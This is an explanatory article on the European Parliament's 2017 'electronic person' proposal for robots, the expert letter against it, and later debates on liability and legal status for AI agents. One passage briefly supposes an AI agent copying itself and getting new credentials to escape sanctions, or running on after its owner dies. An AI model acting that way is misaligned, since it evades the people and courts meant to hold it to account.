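# The European Electronic Personhood Controversy and the Governance of Autonomous AI Agents

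## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017

The European electronic personhood controversy is a dispute over whether the law should ever treat an autonomous machine as a person. It dates from 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and civil law that asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Experts attacked the idea in an open letter in 2018, the EU institutions dropped it, and later EU laws made people and firms responsible for AI.

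The question has returned in a different form now that people and firms give work to AI agents, software that chooses its own steps towards a goal and can send messages or spend money along the way. Someone has to be responsible for what such an agent does. The Parliament asked for much less in 2017 than the phrase "electronic person" suggests, and what it asked for partly determines whether European law is ready to assign that responsibility and whether the old dispute is to blame for any gaps.

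### The legal terms

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. Humans have it, and so do companies. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and go bankrupt, and its shareholders usually do not owe its debts, but it cannot marry. A legislature that creates a new kind of legal person chooses which rights and duties go with the status, so one cannot tell from the term "electronic person" alone whether a robot would hold anything like human rights.

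Liability, in civil law, is a duty to compensate. Before a court can impose it, the court needs attribution, the legal step that treats an act or a loss as belonging to a particular person or firm. The law has several routes to that result:

- Fault liability arises only if the victim shows that someone was careless or intended the harm.
- Strict liability arises without fault, once the victim has shown the harm and its cause.
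- Product liability is the strict liability of a manufacturer for harm that a defect in its product causes. An EU directive of 1985 governed it at the time of the resolution, and an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.
- Vicarious liability makes a principal, such as an employer, pay for harm that someone does while acting on its behalf.

All of these concern harm outside a contract. Contractual liability arises from a broken agreement, so it depends first on whether there was an agreement and who its parties were. Many legal systems also compensate injury and property damage more readily than pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from either.

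The difference between fault and strict liability is central to what follows. Under fault liability, a victim must prove that someone was careless. If a machine learns from experience and then does something nobody could have foreseen, there may be no careless human to sue. Strict liability avoids this problem because it does not require proof of carelessness.

### From working group to plenary vote

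The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015, mainly to draft civil law rules. The group also included members from the committees for industry, the internal market and employment. Its work led to a draft report dated 31 May 2016 by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg social democrat and the rapporteur (the member in charge of the text). Besides addressing liability, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) proposed a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, and a code of conduct for engineers. It also raised the possibility of making companies report how much robots contributed to their results, for tax purposes, and asked member states to seriously consider a general basic income.

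Six other committees gave opinions on the draft, and Parltrack, a website that tracks parliamentary files, lists 926 amendments on the dossier. The Legal Affairs Committee adopted its version on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) then presented that version to the full chamber.

The Parliament's vote could not make law, because as a rule only the Commission may propose EU legislation. Instead, the Parliament used its power under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to request a proposal for a directive, a type of EU law that member states carry over into their own legal systems. In its press release on the vote, the European Parliament (2017) noted that the Commission need not follow such recommendations but must give reasons if it refuses. Had the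 Commission agreed, its proposal would still have needed the approval of both the Parliament and the governments of the member states. Carlos Moedas, then the commissioner for research, called the text a crucial report on the legal questions of robotics and AI, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, but his praise did not oblige the Commission to act.

Accounts of the plenary vote conflict, but the better supported count is 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, a news bulletin on the session, gave those figures, and Insurance Journal (2017) printed them the following week. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an online summary of the file, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats it. The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia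 w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the official minutes, lists 28 separate roll calls on Delvaux's report, ending with the vote on the whole resolution. In an earlier one, on a single recital (a numbered statement of reasons in the preamble), 452 members voted in favour, one more than the summary reports for the entire text. Somebody may have copied the result of a neighbouring roll call into the summary, though this is a guess.

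Parliament passed Delvaux's resolution and kept the clause on electronic persons. But it rejected, by 302 votes to 288 with 22 abstentions, a recital that suggested examining a tax on work performed by robots, and it also dropped the committee's call for a debate on basic income. Delvaux complained that lawmakers "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market," Insurance Journal reported.

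### Why the Parliament thought existing law fell short

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) bases its argument for new rules on robots' autonomy, which it defines as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. It describes this autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", and its argument does not depend on whether robots are conscious. Delvaux's draft had mentioned the day, "if ever", when robots might become self-aware, but the final text has no such passage.

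In Recital AB, the Parliament concluded that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be regarded as "simple tools" in the hands of the manufacturer, operator, owner or user. This directly challenges what may be called the tool framing, the view that an AI system is an instrument and its acts are simply the acts of whoever makes or uses it. It also treats being a tool as a matter of degree. The recital received those 452 votes, only five of them from the liberal ALDE group.

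The conclusions drawn from the claim changed between 2016 and 2017. In the draft, Delvaux concluded that ordinary liability rules were insufficient, that new ones should focus on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts, and that the question of a legal status for robots was becoming urgent. In the final recital, the Parliament only questioned whether the ordinary rules were sufficient and asked for clarity about the liability "of various actors". Delvaux also listed the categories a robot might fall into: natural person, legal person, animal, object, or a new category with its own rights and duties. The Parliament removed the list but kept the possibility of a new category.

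Recitals AD to AI set out the supposed gap. Members wrote that existing rules cover cases where a robot's act can be traced to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it. In their view, a robot's autonomous decisions cannot be traced to a human in this way, and nobody can fully predict how a robot that learns from its own experience will behave. Traditional rules would then fail to identify who should pay.

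This reasoning does not show that the law would have no person or firm to hold responsible. In recital AD itself, the Parliament accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on what anyone could have foreseen. The gap that members described is therefore mainly in fault liability. It extends to product liability where a victim cannot show a defect, which may be hard if a robot worked as designed and learned the harmful behaviour later. Both gaps create real difficulties for victims, but a legislature could close either one by extending strict liability to more people.

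Recital AG concerns contracts. The Parliament declared that machines designed to choose their counterparts, negotiate terms, conclude contracts and decide whether and how to perform them make the traditional rules "inapplicable". Members then did little to address this problem. The operative paragraphs on liability and the recommendations in the annex deal with damage, and no paragraph proposes a rule on when a machine's agreement binds the person who deployed it.

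### The six options

Delvaux's draft had made a choice about the liability regime: strict liability "as a rule". The final resolution withdrew it. Paragraph 53 leaves the Commission to decide, after a thorough evaluation, between strict liability and what the Parliament called a risk management approach, which looks past the person who was negligent to the person best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects. Paragraph 59 then asks the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions when it assesses the impact of a future law, and gives six examples, lettered (a) to (f):

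- (a) Compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, "where relevant and necessary". Producers or owners would have to buy cover for the damage their robots might cause, as already happens with cars.
- (b) A compensation fund, which would pay where no insurance covers the damage and might serve other purposes as well.
- (c) Limited liability for the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a compensation fund, or who joins with the others in taking out insurance.
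- (d) A choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and an individual fund for each category of robot, and between a one-off fee when a robot goes on the market and periodic payments during its lifetime.
- (e) A public EU register in which an individual number would link each robot to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the nature of the fund, the limits of its liability for damage to property, and the names and functions of the contributors.
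- (f) A specific legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause.

The committee's version contained a seventh item, (g), an instrument for consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers. The text the plenary adopted does not include it.

Options (a) to (e) would in effect allow victims to be paid without first establishing which human made the mistake. The Parliament noted that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible, from the programmer to the user. Members of the internal market committee were less convinced that anything needed changing. In an opinion attached to the committee report, they suggested that existing practice among operators,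 manufacturers and insurers might be enough, at least for autonomous vehicles, as it had been for earlier technologies.

Paragraph 52 restricts the limited liability in option (c), which would otherwise appear to favour industry. In it, the European Parliament insisted that the future law must not restrict the type or extent of damages, or the forms of compensation, merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. This guarantee applies to all cases "other than those of damage to property". Suppose a warehouse robot backed by a €1 million fund topples a row of shelves, destroying stock worth €3 million and breaking a worker's leg. Under Delvaux's draft, the owner of the stock could claim only up to the limits of the fund, while the worker's claim had no ceiling. The final version of (c) is vaguer, but paragraph 52 and the reference to property damage in (e) suggest the same division. Read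 literally, the guarantee would also protect a person who had lost only money, since pure economic loss is not damage to property, but there is no sign that members were thinking of that case.

### From "specific rights and obligations" to a duty to pay

The Parliament cut back option (f) more than the other five. Under the 2016 draft, electronic persons would have had "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage, and the status would have applied wherever robots made smart autonomous decisions or otherwise dealt independently with third parties. In 2017 the Parliament removed the rights and every obligation except the duty to make good damage. It also deferred the status to "the long run" and proposed only "possibly" applying it to autonomous decisions and dealings with third parties.

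A robot's duty to pay compensation is worth little to a victim if the robot owns nothing. Delvaux's draft began to address this problem. Its compensation fund would have allowed financial operations "in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations, or payments for services the robot had performed, which would in effect have given the robot an income. The Parliament cut that passage, but option (b) still provides that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, without specifying what else it would do. Under the adopted text, an electronic person would therefore owe compensation but have no stated means of paying it. The money would presumably have come from the insurance or the funds in (a) to (e). Those could compensate a victim without making the robot a person, and members did not explain what the status would add.

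Electronic personhood carried little weight in the resolution, appearing only in the list of things to study. Parliament formally requested a directive in paragraph 65 and asked the Commission to follow the recommendations in the annex, which recommend an obligatory insurance scheme and a supplementary fund but do not mention electronic persons. The Commission could therefore have granted the whole legislative request without creating any electronic persons.

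Paragraph 56 also places responsibility, for the time being, on "a human and not a robot". The matching paragraph of Delvaux's draft had no such statement, although the voluntary code of conduct for engineers in the draft's annex already treated humans rather than robots as the responsible agents. The Parliament also reversed the paragraph's opening rule. Delvaux had proposed that the greater a robot's capacity to learn or its autonomy, the lower the responsibility of other parties should be, while a long "education" would increase the responsibility of its "teacher". Under that rule, part of the responsibility for a very autonomous robot would fall on no human, and an electronic person would be an obvious candidate to bear it. Under the final wording, greater autonomy and longer training both increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer, so that part is no longer left unassigned and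 there is much less need for (f).

In the same paragraph as the new rule, members warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills a robot acquires strictly by itself when deciding who is responsible for its harmful behaviour. This weakens the rule, because the trainer seems to have a defence if the behaviour was self-taught, and the paragraph does not name anyone else to hold responsible. Who would be liable in such a case would have depended on whether the Commission chose strict liability, which paragraph 53 left open.

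### Robots then, agents now

The resolution refers to "robotics and AI" throughout, and an early recital mentions "bots" as well as robots and androids, but the definition it requests is narrower. In paragraph 1, the Parliament asks the Commission for a common EU definition of the smart autonomous robot that takes account of five characteristics: the robot acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment; it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion); it has "at least a minor physical support"; it adapts its behaviour to its environment; and it is not alive in the biological sense. Delvaux's draft had required simply a physical support, so the Parliament loosened the condition but kept it. Because the machines that the resolution discusses one by one are driverless vehicles, drones, care robots, surgical robots and robotic prostheses, the phrase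 "minor physical support" probably does not cover a server, though one could argue that it does.

An AI agent, as people use the term in 2026, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which other software connects to a browser, an email account or a payment service. A shop owner might tell an agent to find cheaper packaging, and the agent might compare suppliers, negotiate by email and place an order without checking with the owner. This freedom to decide how to do the job is called delegated autonomy. Such an agent shares most of the features on the Parliament's list, but it has no body. The robots of 2017 were single machines, each with an owner and a location, and people mostly feared that they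 would injure someone or break something. An agent runs on servers that its user may never see, and thousands of copies can work at once, so it is unclear what an individual registration number would identify. One firm may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third set the task, which makes it hard to say who the "trainer" of paragraph 56 would be. When an agent goes wrong, the likely damage is lost money, leaked data or an unwanted contract. Recital AG comes closest to describing an agent, since it mentions machines that choose a counterpart and negotiate terms, but the Parliament had proposed almost nothing on contracts.

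## The case for a limited legal status for machines

The Parliament left open what a legal status would add to insurance or a compensation fund, a question legal scholars had been working on since at least 1992. Their best arguments don't rely on any claim about what goes on inside a machine. On this view, a legislature can give a robot or a program a name, some money and standing in court to help the people who deal with it, just as it does for a company.

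When many parties contribute to a harm, it can be hard to establish who is responsible. Suppose one firm builds a delivery robot, a second writes its software, a third adapts the software for a particular city and a fourth runs the service. The robot keeps learning after it leaves the factory, and it later drives through a shop window. Each firm can show that it took reasonable care, and each can blame the other three. The shopkeeper has to find out whether any of them was careless, mostly from records that the firms themselves hold, and may find that none was.

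Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for harm that cannot be traced to a responsible person. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) gives the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 as an example, because trading programs can interact to produce a collapse that no human intended or could have predicted. AI agents may make responsibility even harder to trace. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that one company may supply an agent's base model, another the further training and a third the data.

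Strict liability for the firm running the robot could also close this gap, so supporters have to show that the status would add something.

### A robot with its own fund

The mechanism is modeled on the company. The firms register the robot and pay into a fund that belongs to the robot rather than to any of them. People the robot harms can bring claims against it, and insurers can cover it as they would a business.

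Suppose the fund holds €500,000 and the robot causes €300,000 of property damage. The victim sues the robot, proves the damage and that the robot caused it, and the fund pays the €300,000. The victim does not have to show which of the four firms was at fault. The firms can argue afterwards, at their own expense, about who should refill the fund.

That leaves €200,000. If nobody tops up the fund and the robot causes €400,000 of damage to someone else, the second victim receives €200,000 and the other €200,000 goes unpaid. If both victims had instead claimed at once, and the court had divided the fund in proportion to their losses, each would have recovered about 71% of their loss, or roughly €214,000 for the first and €286,000 for the second.

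The second victim can recover the rest only if the firms remain liable along with the robot. In that case, the victim can still sue them under the ordinary rules by proving fault or a defect, and is no worse off than if the fund had never existed. If the robot's liability replaces theirs, the victim bears the remaining loss, and the firms have a reason to keep the fund small and take less care, which is a central worry of the opponents. The case for the status is much stronger if the firms remain liable. The Parliament left the choice open in 2017, although its guarantee of full compensation would not have covered property damage like this.

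Even in its stronger form, the scheme does not obviously need a legal person. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, argues that lawmakers can register robots, endow them with capital and make their finances transparent without any kind of personhood. An insurer could pay the first victim's €300,000 just as well. Legal personality offers a ready-made package. It keeps the robot's money separate from the firms' money, so that if the firm running the service goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot take the fund. It also gives victims one defendant that stays the same when the firms merge, sell the robot or close. A statute could provide each of these protections separately, so the advantage of legal personality is convenience, and its size depends on how many such provisions lawmakers would otherwise have to write from scratch.

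### Companies and ships

The usual precedent for giving machines legal status is the company. A company cannot think or suffer, but the law treats it as a person because this lets investors pool money for the long term and gives outsiders a predictable party to deal with. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, suggested that it may eventually make sense to give AI systems a separate legal existence too, with company-like limits on the liability of their designers, manufacturers and owners. It argued on economic grounds that society might not unlock the full potential of AI without such limits.

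The analogy shows that a legislature has the power to create such a person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality and AI, finds little doubt that a state could do so, and adds that other states would probably recognise the result. It also notes that scholars and law reform bodies have proposed such legal entities for driverless cars, whose behaviour neither the "driver" nor the manufacturer may be able to control or predict.

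The analogy is weaker as a reason for using that power. Companies, governments and religious bodies are all made up of people, as the same study notes. A fine on a company takes money from its shareholders, who can replace the directors. A fine on a robot has a similar effect only if the people who paid into its fund also control how it behaves. In the example above, the firm that runs the delivery service and the firm that wrote the software both have some control, but an investor who only put up capital would have none.

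Maritime law offers a closer parallel. In an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing, a claimant sues the ship itself. The court can arrest the ship and, if the owners do not appear and satisfy the claim, sell it or its cargo to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that this rule arose from practical need, because a ship can do immense harm while its owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies. They would apply the same logic to an AI agent with no traceable owner, so that a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

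Lawyers disagree about whether these cases make the ship a person. Chopra and White's conference paper *Artificial Agents* says that English admiralty law treats it as one. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, say that such suits do not make the ship a person. On their reading, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) gave the court authority over the casks, whoever owned them, without holding the casks themselves responsible. The difference hardly matters to a creditor, who is paid from the sale either way. The ship analogy is therefore a good argument for giving courts something to seize, but it does little to justify calling that thing a person.

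Software is also much easier to duplicate than a ship. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as business owners may start a "phoenix" company to escape the old company's debts. One remedy they describe is to give every agent a persistent identity and require substantial funds behind each one.

The hardest case Leibo and colleagues consider is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Strict liability for the owner is little help if no owner is left. They consider it insufficient to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, partly because sponsors may argue that they could not foresee what the agent would do, and partly because sponsors die, or hide behind anonymous companies and decentralised networks.

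Strict liability answers the first argument. The second is stronger, but people who hide an agent's ownership will probably not register the agent or give it a fund. Registration would work against them only if banks and cloud providers refused to serve unregistered agents, and those businesses could just as easily refuse agents without a sponsor. The status would be most useful where an honest owner registered the agent properly and then died or went out of business. Even then, inheritance or insolvency law would normally pass the agent to someone else.

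### Solum's trustee

The American law professor Lawrence Solum made much of the argument before there were machines it could apply to. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, someone who holds property and manages it for another person's benefit. Solum imagined three stages. At first, the program helps a human trustee invest, pay the beneficiaries and file tax returns. Then the program becomes better at investing than the human, people who set up trusts instruct the trustee to follow its advice, and one human ends up nominally in charge of thousands of trusts. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

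One objection is that a program could not compensate the trust if it managed the money carelessly. Solum replied that it could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. If the premium were reasonable, the program could in practice bear both the duty of care and the liability for breaching it. He accepted that insurers may refuse to cover intentional wrongdoing and that nobody can jail a program. He thought a program incapable of stealing would not need to be deterred, but he had no simple answer for people who believe that punishment should give wrongdoers what they deserve.

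The electronic person proposed in 2017 had no means of paying claims. An insurer could have provided the money, and could have kept paying after a €500,000 fund ran out if the policy limit was high enough. But the argument depends on insurers offering cover at an affordable price. They set premiums largely from past losses, which are a worse guide to a system that keeps changing.

Solum's other objection was that a program might lack the judgment a trustee needs. If a trust told its trustee to invest in Imperial Russian bonds and a revolution then made them worthless, a human would stop buying, but a program might carry on. A trustee may also have to treat beneficiaries with competing needs fairly, or decide when to settle a lawsuit. Since the law lets anyone who qualifies as a trustee run even the most complex trust, Solum concluded that a program would need broad competence to qualify under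 existing rules. He also considered a more limited status, covering only simple trusts that require little discretion, provided somebody could take over when something unexpected happened. The objection about judgment weakens as systems improve, but the objection about compensation remains, because even a very capable program cannot pay anyone if it has no money or insurance.

### Chopra and White on expedience

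In a conference paper, Samir Chopra, then a computer scientist at Brooklyn College, and Laurence White, then at the UK's financial regulator, compared five ways the law could explain contracts made by software. They found that personhood was not necessary to explain them. Its main advantage would be that a customer could sue the program itself for exceeding its authority, but they doubted that many customers would need to.

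Chopra and White also identified two practical difficulties. First, if many copies of a program work together, it is unclear whether they are one person or several, although a public register could settle the point by decree. Second, a program needs assets to pay its debts. They suggested that it might get them through "ordinary gainful employment" for its users or operators, in which case the machine would earn the fund itself instead of its makers depositing it.

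Chopra and White went further in their later book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, and argued for legal personhood. They distinguished dependent persons, who exercise their legal powers under somebody's supervision, as a child does, from independent persons, who need no supervision. They expected the dependent form to come first. In the book's conclusion, which Chopra (2013) reprinted in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, they wrote that the law might recognise artificial agents as persons "for reasons of expedience" while full moral personhood waited for more sophisticated capacities.

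Their test for the earlier step is a comparison of costs and benefits. Lawmakers would have to ask whether the people using agents have enough incentive and money to give the agents adequate capital, whether registers and insurance are necessary, and what the litigation would cost. Chopra and White predicted that once artificial agents have significant executive power, society would gain nothing by continuing to deny them legal personality. That prediction does not follow from the test, because even then it could be cheaper to make the agents' owners pay.

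### Kurki's bundle

Much of this argument assumes that legal personality can be divided into parts. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki has worked out those parts most carefully, though he does not argue for or against AI personhood. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), he treats personhood as a bundle of separable "incidents", such as owning property, making contracts, being liable for harm and not being anyone's property.

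Some incidents of legal personhood, however, depend on others. Kurki points out that an AI system cannot be liable to pay compensation unless it can own property. The electronic person of 2017 would therefore have needed at least the right to own the money it was supposed to pay out, even though the Parliament had deleted the word "rights" from the clause. A person can have duties without property, and Kurki gives the example of the American slave, whom the law could punish as a criminal. But a machine in that position could only be sanctioned by measures like disabling it, which do not compensate a victim.

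Kurki also separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they use the word "person". The first is how far the machine's money is separate from its owner's, and the second is how far the machine can act without anyone being able to overrule it. The table applies both questions to an AI system that trades shares for a bank.

| Arrangement | Whose money is at risk | Who controls the trades |
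|---|---|---|
| The program is a tool | The bank's | Every trade counts as the bank's own |
| The program is a representative | The bank's, or partly the program's own | The bank can disown some trades |
| The program runs a subsidiary of the bank | The subsidiary's | The program does, but the bank may keep a power to cancel trades and can end the arrangement |
| The program runs a company that has no owners | The company's | The program alone |

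Kurki considers the AI system a full legal person only in the last row. The subsidiary is an extension of the bank, which can close it at any time. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot with a €500,000 fund would probably not be a full person, since the firms own it and can scrap it. It would have a few incidents of personhood, which may be all that its victims need.

The company without owners is a thought experiment by the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern. A founder sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that an algorithm will make all the company's decisions, and then withdraws. The model statute that Bayern discusses lets a company go without members for only ninety days, but he argues that the founder can waive that limit. Kurki does not vouch for the legal argument, but he would accept that the AI system was a legal person if it worked. He thinks a legal system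 would likely be making a moral error, though, if it kept protecting the AI system after the AI had stopped serving any human purpose.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Interest in the idea returned as AI agents began to act in the economy, and the newer proposals differ considerably in what they would grant. Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, argues that as a precaution it is better to build a reversible legal structure now than to improvise one later, because nobody knows how autonomous AI systems will become or whether they might have interests.

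Brensing's structure has two companies. An AI system runs the day-to-day business of an operating company, which can own assets and make contracts. A holding company controlled by a natural person owns the operating company and can veto its decisions or shut it down. The operating company must publish quarterly reports, submit to annual audits, and spend half its net profit on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy concerning AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities. Crime or a serious security breach automatically suspends the AI system's control. He says that a pilot is under development in Cyprus.

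His conditions for legal status include eleven markers of autonomy, among them setting sub-goals, planning over long periods and causing consequences that no single human directly caused. Agents already in use meet several of the other markers, such as writing their own tools and recovering from errors, so the list is less strict than it sounds and would not single out a rare class of machine.

In this design the legal person is an ordinary company, and the AI system has no legal status. This makes the design easy to try without new legislation, but closer to a well-supervised subsidiary than to an electronic person. The liability rules are also somewhat inconsistent. Brensing says that the holding company bears ultimate liability, which would cover the second victim's missing €200,000 if the holding company could afford it. Elsewhere he relies on courts to hold the people behind the structure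 liable when somebody uses it to evade legal obligations, which would not apply to an honest business that ran out of money. An express guarantee from the holding company would solve the problem.

Other proposals give the status directly to the agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), whom Brensing quotes, suggest that agents could sue and be sued in their own names if they hold assets a court can seize. This applies the fund mechanism to software. According to Brensing, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) would instead impose legal duties on agents and have developers design them to refuse unlawful instructions. Such duties aim to prevent harm and require no fund, but they don't give victims anyone new to sue.

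Salib and Goldstein (2024) would grant AI systems private rights, such as the right to own property, to make humans safer. As Leibo and colleagues summarize the argument, a system with property has a reason to avoid penalties because it has something to lose. For example, an agent might gain €100,000 by breaking a rule, with a 50% chance of being caught and fined €250,000. The expected fine is €125,000, which is more than the gain. But a court cannot collect more than the agent owns. If the agent owns €150,000, its expected loss falls to €75,000 and the fine no longer deters it, and if it owns nothing, no fine of any size would deter it.

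This argument uses the agent's assets to deter the agent itself, whereas the compensation fund uses them to pay victims. The firms that pay into a robot's fund lose money when it compensates a victim, so they have a reason to make the robot safer even if the robot does not respond to the loss. Deterring the machine works only if it values its property and plans around the risk of losing it, which researchers would have to establish for each kind of system. Kurki notes that the threat of being disabled could influence any goal-directed system, even one with no interest in its own survival, because a disabled system cannot achieve its goals. Property would then be useful mainly for smaller, graduated penalties, and it would also give a badly behaved system more resources to use in causing harm.

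### Liability and moral status

These liability arguments do not depend on whether a machine can suffer or deserves respect, but the two subjects have been hard to separate. In October 2017, eight months after the Parliament's vote, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from a Hong Kong company. Pagallo discusses the two events together and complains that the Parliament's clause leaves unclear whether it means full legal personhood or only accountability in contracts and business. He favours exploring new forms of accountability and rejects full personhood for the foreseeable future. The wording supports the narrower reading, since the clause mentions only a duty to pay and does not propose protecting robots for their own sake.

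Protecting a machine for its own sake would not necessarily require making it a legal person. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans gratuitous cruelty to household robots because people believe that the robots feel pain. If the robots did matter morally, the Act would give them rights but would not make them legal persons, just as similar laws do not make animals legal persons. Conversely, Solum observed that companies have constitutional rights without equivalent moral rights. He considered whether an AI system should have rights for its own sake, such as freedom from ownership, in a separate thought experiment set much further in the future than the one about an AI trustee.

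Brensing says he keeps moral status and legal agency separate, but his precautionary argument partly depends on mixing them. He argues that wrongly granting a machine moral consideration wastes money and complicates the law, while wrongly refusing it could cause serious suffering. If he is right, that is a reason to protect AI systems from mistreatment, but it has little bearing on whether one of them should run a company in Cyprus.

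Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from non-fictional persons, such as humans, whom the law recognises because of what they are. Recognition as a non-fictional person goes with what the United Nations calls legal identity and brings basic rights such as the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery. They question whether the law can remain coherent if it keeps classifying very humanlike machines as objects while people try to marry them, leave them inheritances or set them free. They see the case for personhood for some advanced and clearly individual future systems as a case for the non-fictional kind, which would grant far more than the Parliament considered. They do not think the time for this has come, because they think the law may be able to manage today's liability disputes while still treating AI systems as objects.

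## The case against electronic persons

Opponents of electronic persons worried most that a robot's fund would replace, rather than add to, the liability of the firms behind the robot. Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, led the campaign against the idea in 2018. She had already presented her objections to the Parliament in 2016, at its request.

### From a commissioned study to an open letter

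The Legal Affairs Committee asked Nevejans to assess Delvaux's draft, and she completed her study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, in October 2016, four months before the plenary vote. Nevejans (2016) approved of much of the draft and fully supported the rule that victims should not receive less because a robot had caused the harm. But she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate" and thought that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

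The final resolution leaves out several passages she criticised, including the one on rights for electronic persons, but it keeps the idea of an electronic person. Members may have cut those passages on her advice or reached the same view on their own.

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics, and Nevejans feared that it would take up the idea of electronic personhood. She wrote an open letter to the Commission in March, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), and circulated an appeal for signatures. In the appeal, *AI and Robotics* (2018), she explained that she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk and already had more than 100 signatories. She also told colleagues that the Parliament had proposed adopting legal personality for robots. This was an overstatement, since the Parliament had only asked for the idea to be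 studied, but she reproduced the clause in full below her signature.

Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, counted 156 signatories to the letter from 14 countries on 11 April, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, which printed the letter in full, reported 220, and the total reached 257 by 8 June. These numbers show that the opposition was broad and well organised, but they don't measure what experts in general thought, since people who disagreed had no letter of their own to sign.

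The signatories objected only to paragraph 59(f), not to regulation in general. They called the status it proposed "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", in the English text quoted in Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. Delcker reported that they considered the EU's existing civil law sufficient, but that claim does not appear in the letter UP' Magazine printed, in which they ask the EU to create a workable framework for robotics and AI.

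### Whether anyone could prove liability

The letter's signatories first argue that supporters of electronic personhood wrongly assumed nobody could prove liability for damage caused by autonomous, self-learning robots.

The Parliament had not gone quite that far, since it accepted that strict liability could still apply. This supports the signatories' main point, because a legislature that can make a firm strictly liable does not need to create a legal person for victims to sue.

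Finding the cause of an accident can still be hard, as Nevejans conceded in 2016. She gave the example of a firm that rents out a self-learning robot to a series of shops for product demonstrations. Each shop teaches the robot something, so after an accident it may be impossible to tell whose teaching caused it. She proposed holding the rental firm liable unless the evidence points to someone else. The victim then knows from the start whom to sue, and the firm can insure itself or recover the money from its customers under their contracts.

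The signatories also thought the Parliament had been taken in by hype. They blamed a picture of robots distorted by films and sensational press reports, and "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. Their criticism had some merit in 2018. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield who signed the letter, told Delcker that lawmakers saw the humanoid robot Sophia and believed what they saw "because they're not engineers".

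This objection has held up less well than the others. In 2016, Nevejans doubted that within 10 to 15 years a robot could take part in legal life without a human controlling it. Ten years later, AI agents negotiate and place orders with little supervision, though they still do so on somebody's behalf.

*Tool or Colleague?*, a later essay against AI personhood, makes a version of the case that depends less on the state of the technology. It argues that people who see a mind behind a chatbot's surprising answers are confusing autonomy with unpredictability. That may well be right about minds, but it makes little difference to liability, because a victim who has to prove carelessness faces the same problem whether the machine made a real choice or produced a random result that nobody could foresee.

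A status reserved for "the most sophisticated autonomous robots" needs a test of autonomy. The Utrecht researcher who wrote the RENFORCE Blog post signed the letter after a May 2018 seminar on the subject, and asked how anyone would know that a computer was making decisions. One could say that the Game of Life makes decisions, and it is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules. Nevejans had pointed out that if autonomous robots had their own liability regime, many lawsuits would have to start with an expert's report on whether the robot qualified. A public register could spare the courts that work, but officials would still need criteria for deciding which machines to register.

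At the same seminar, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU has the power to create such a person, a problem the letter does not mention. The EU can harmonise national laws where its internal market requires it, but an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be difficult to justify on that basis.

### Three models of a legal person

The signatories then argued that legal personality for a robot was "inappropriate whatever the legal status model", and considered the models of the natural person, the company and the trust in turn.

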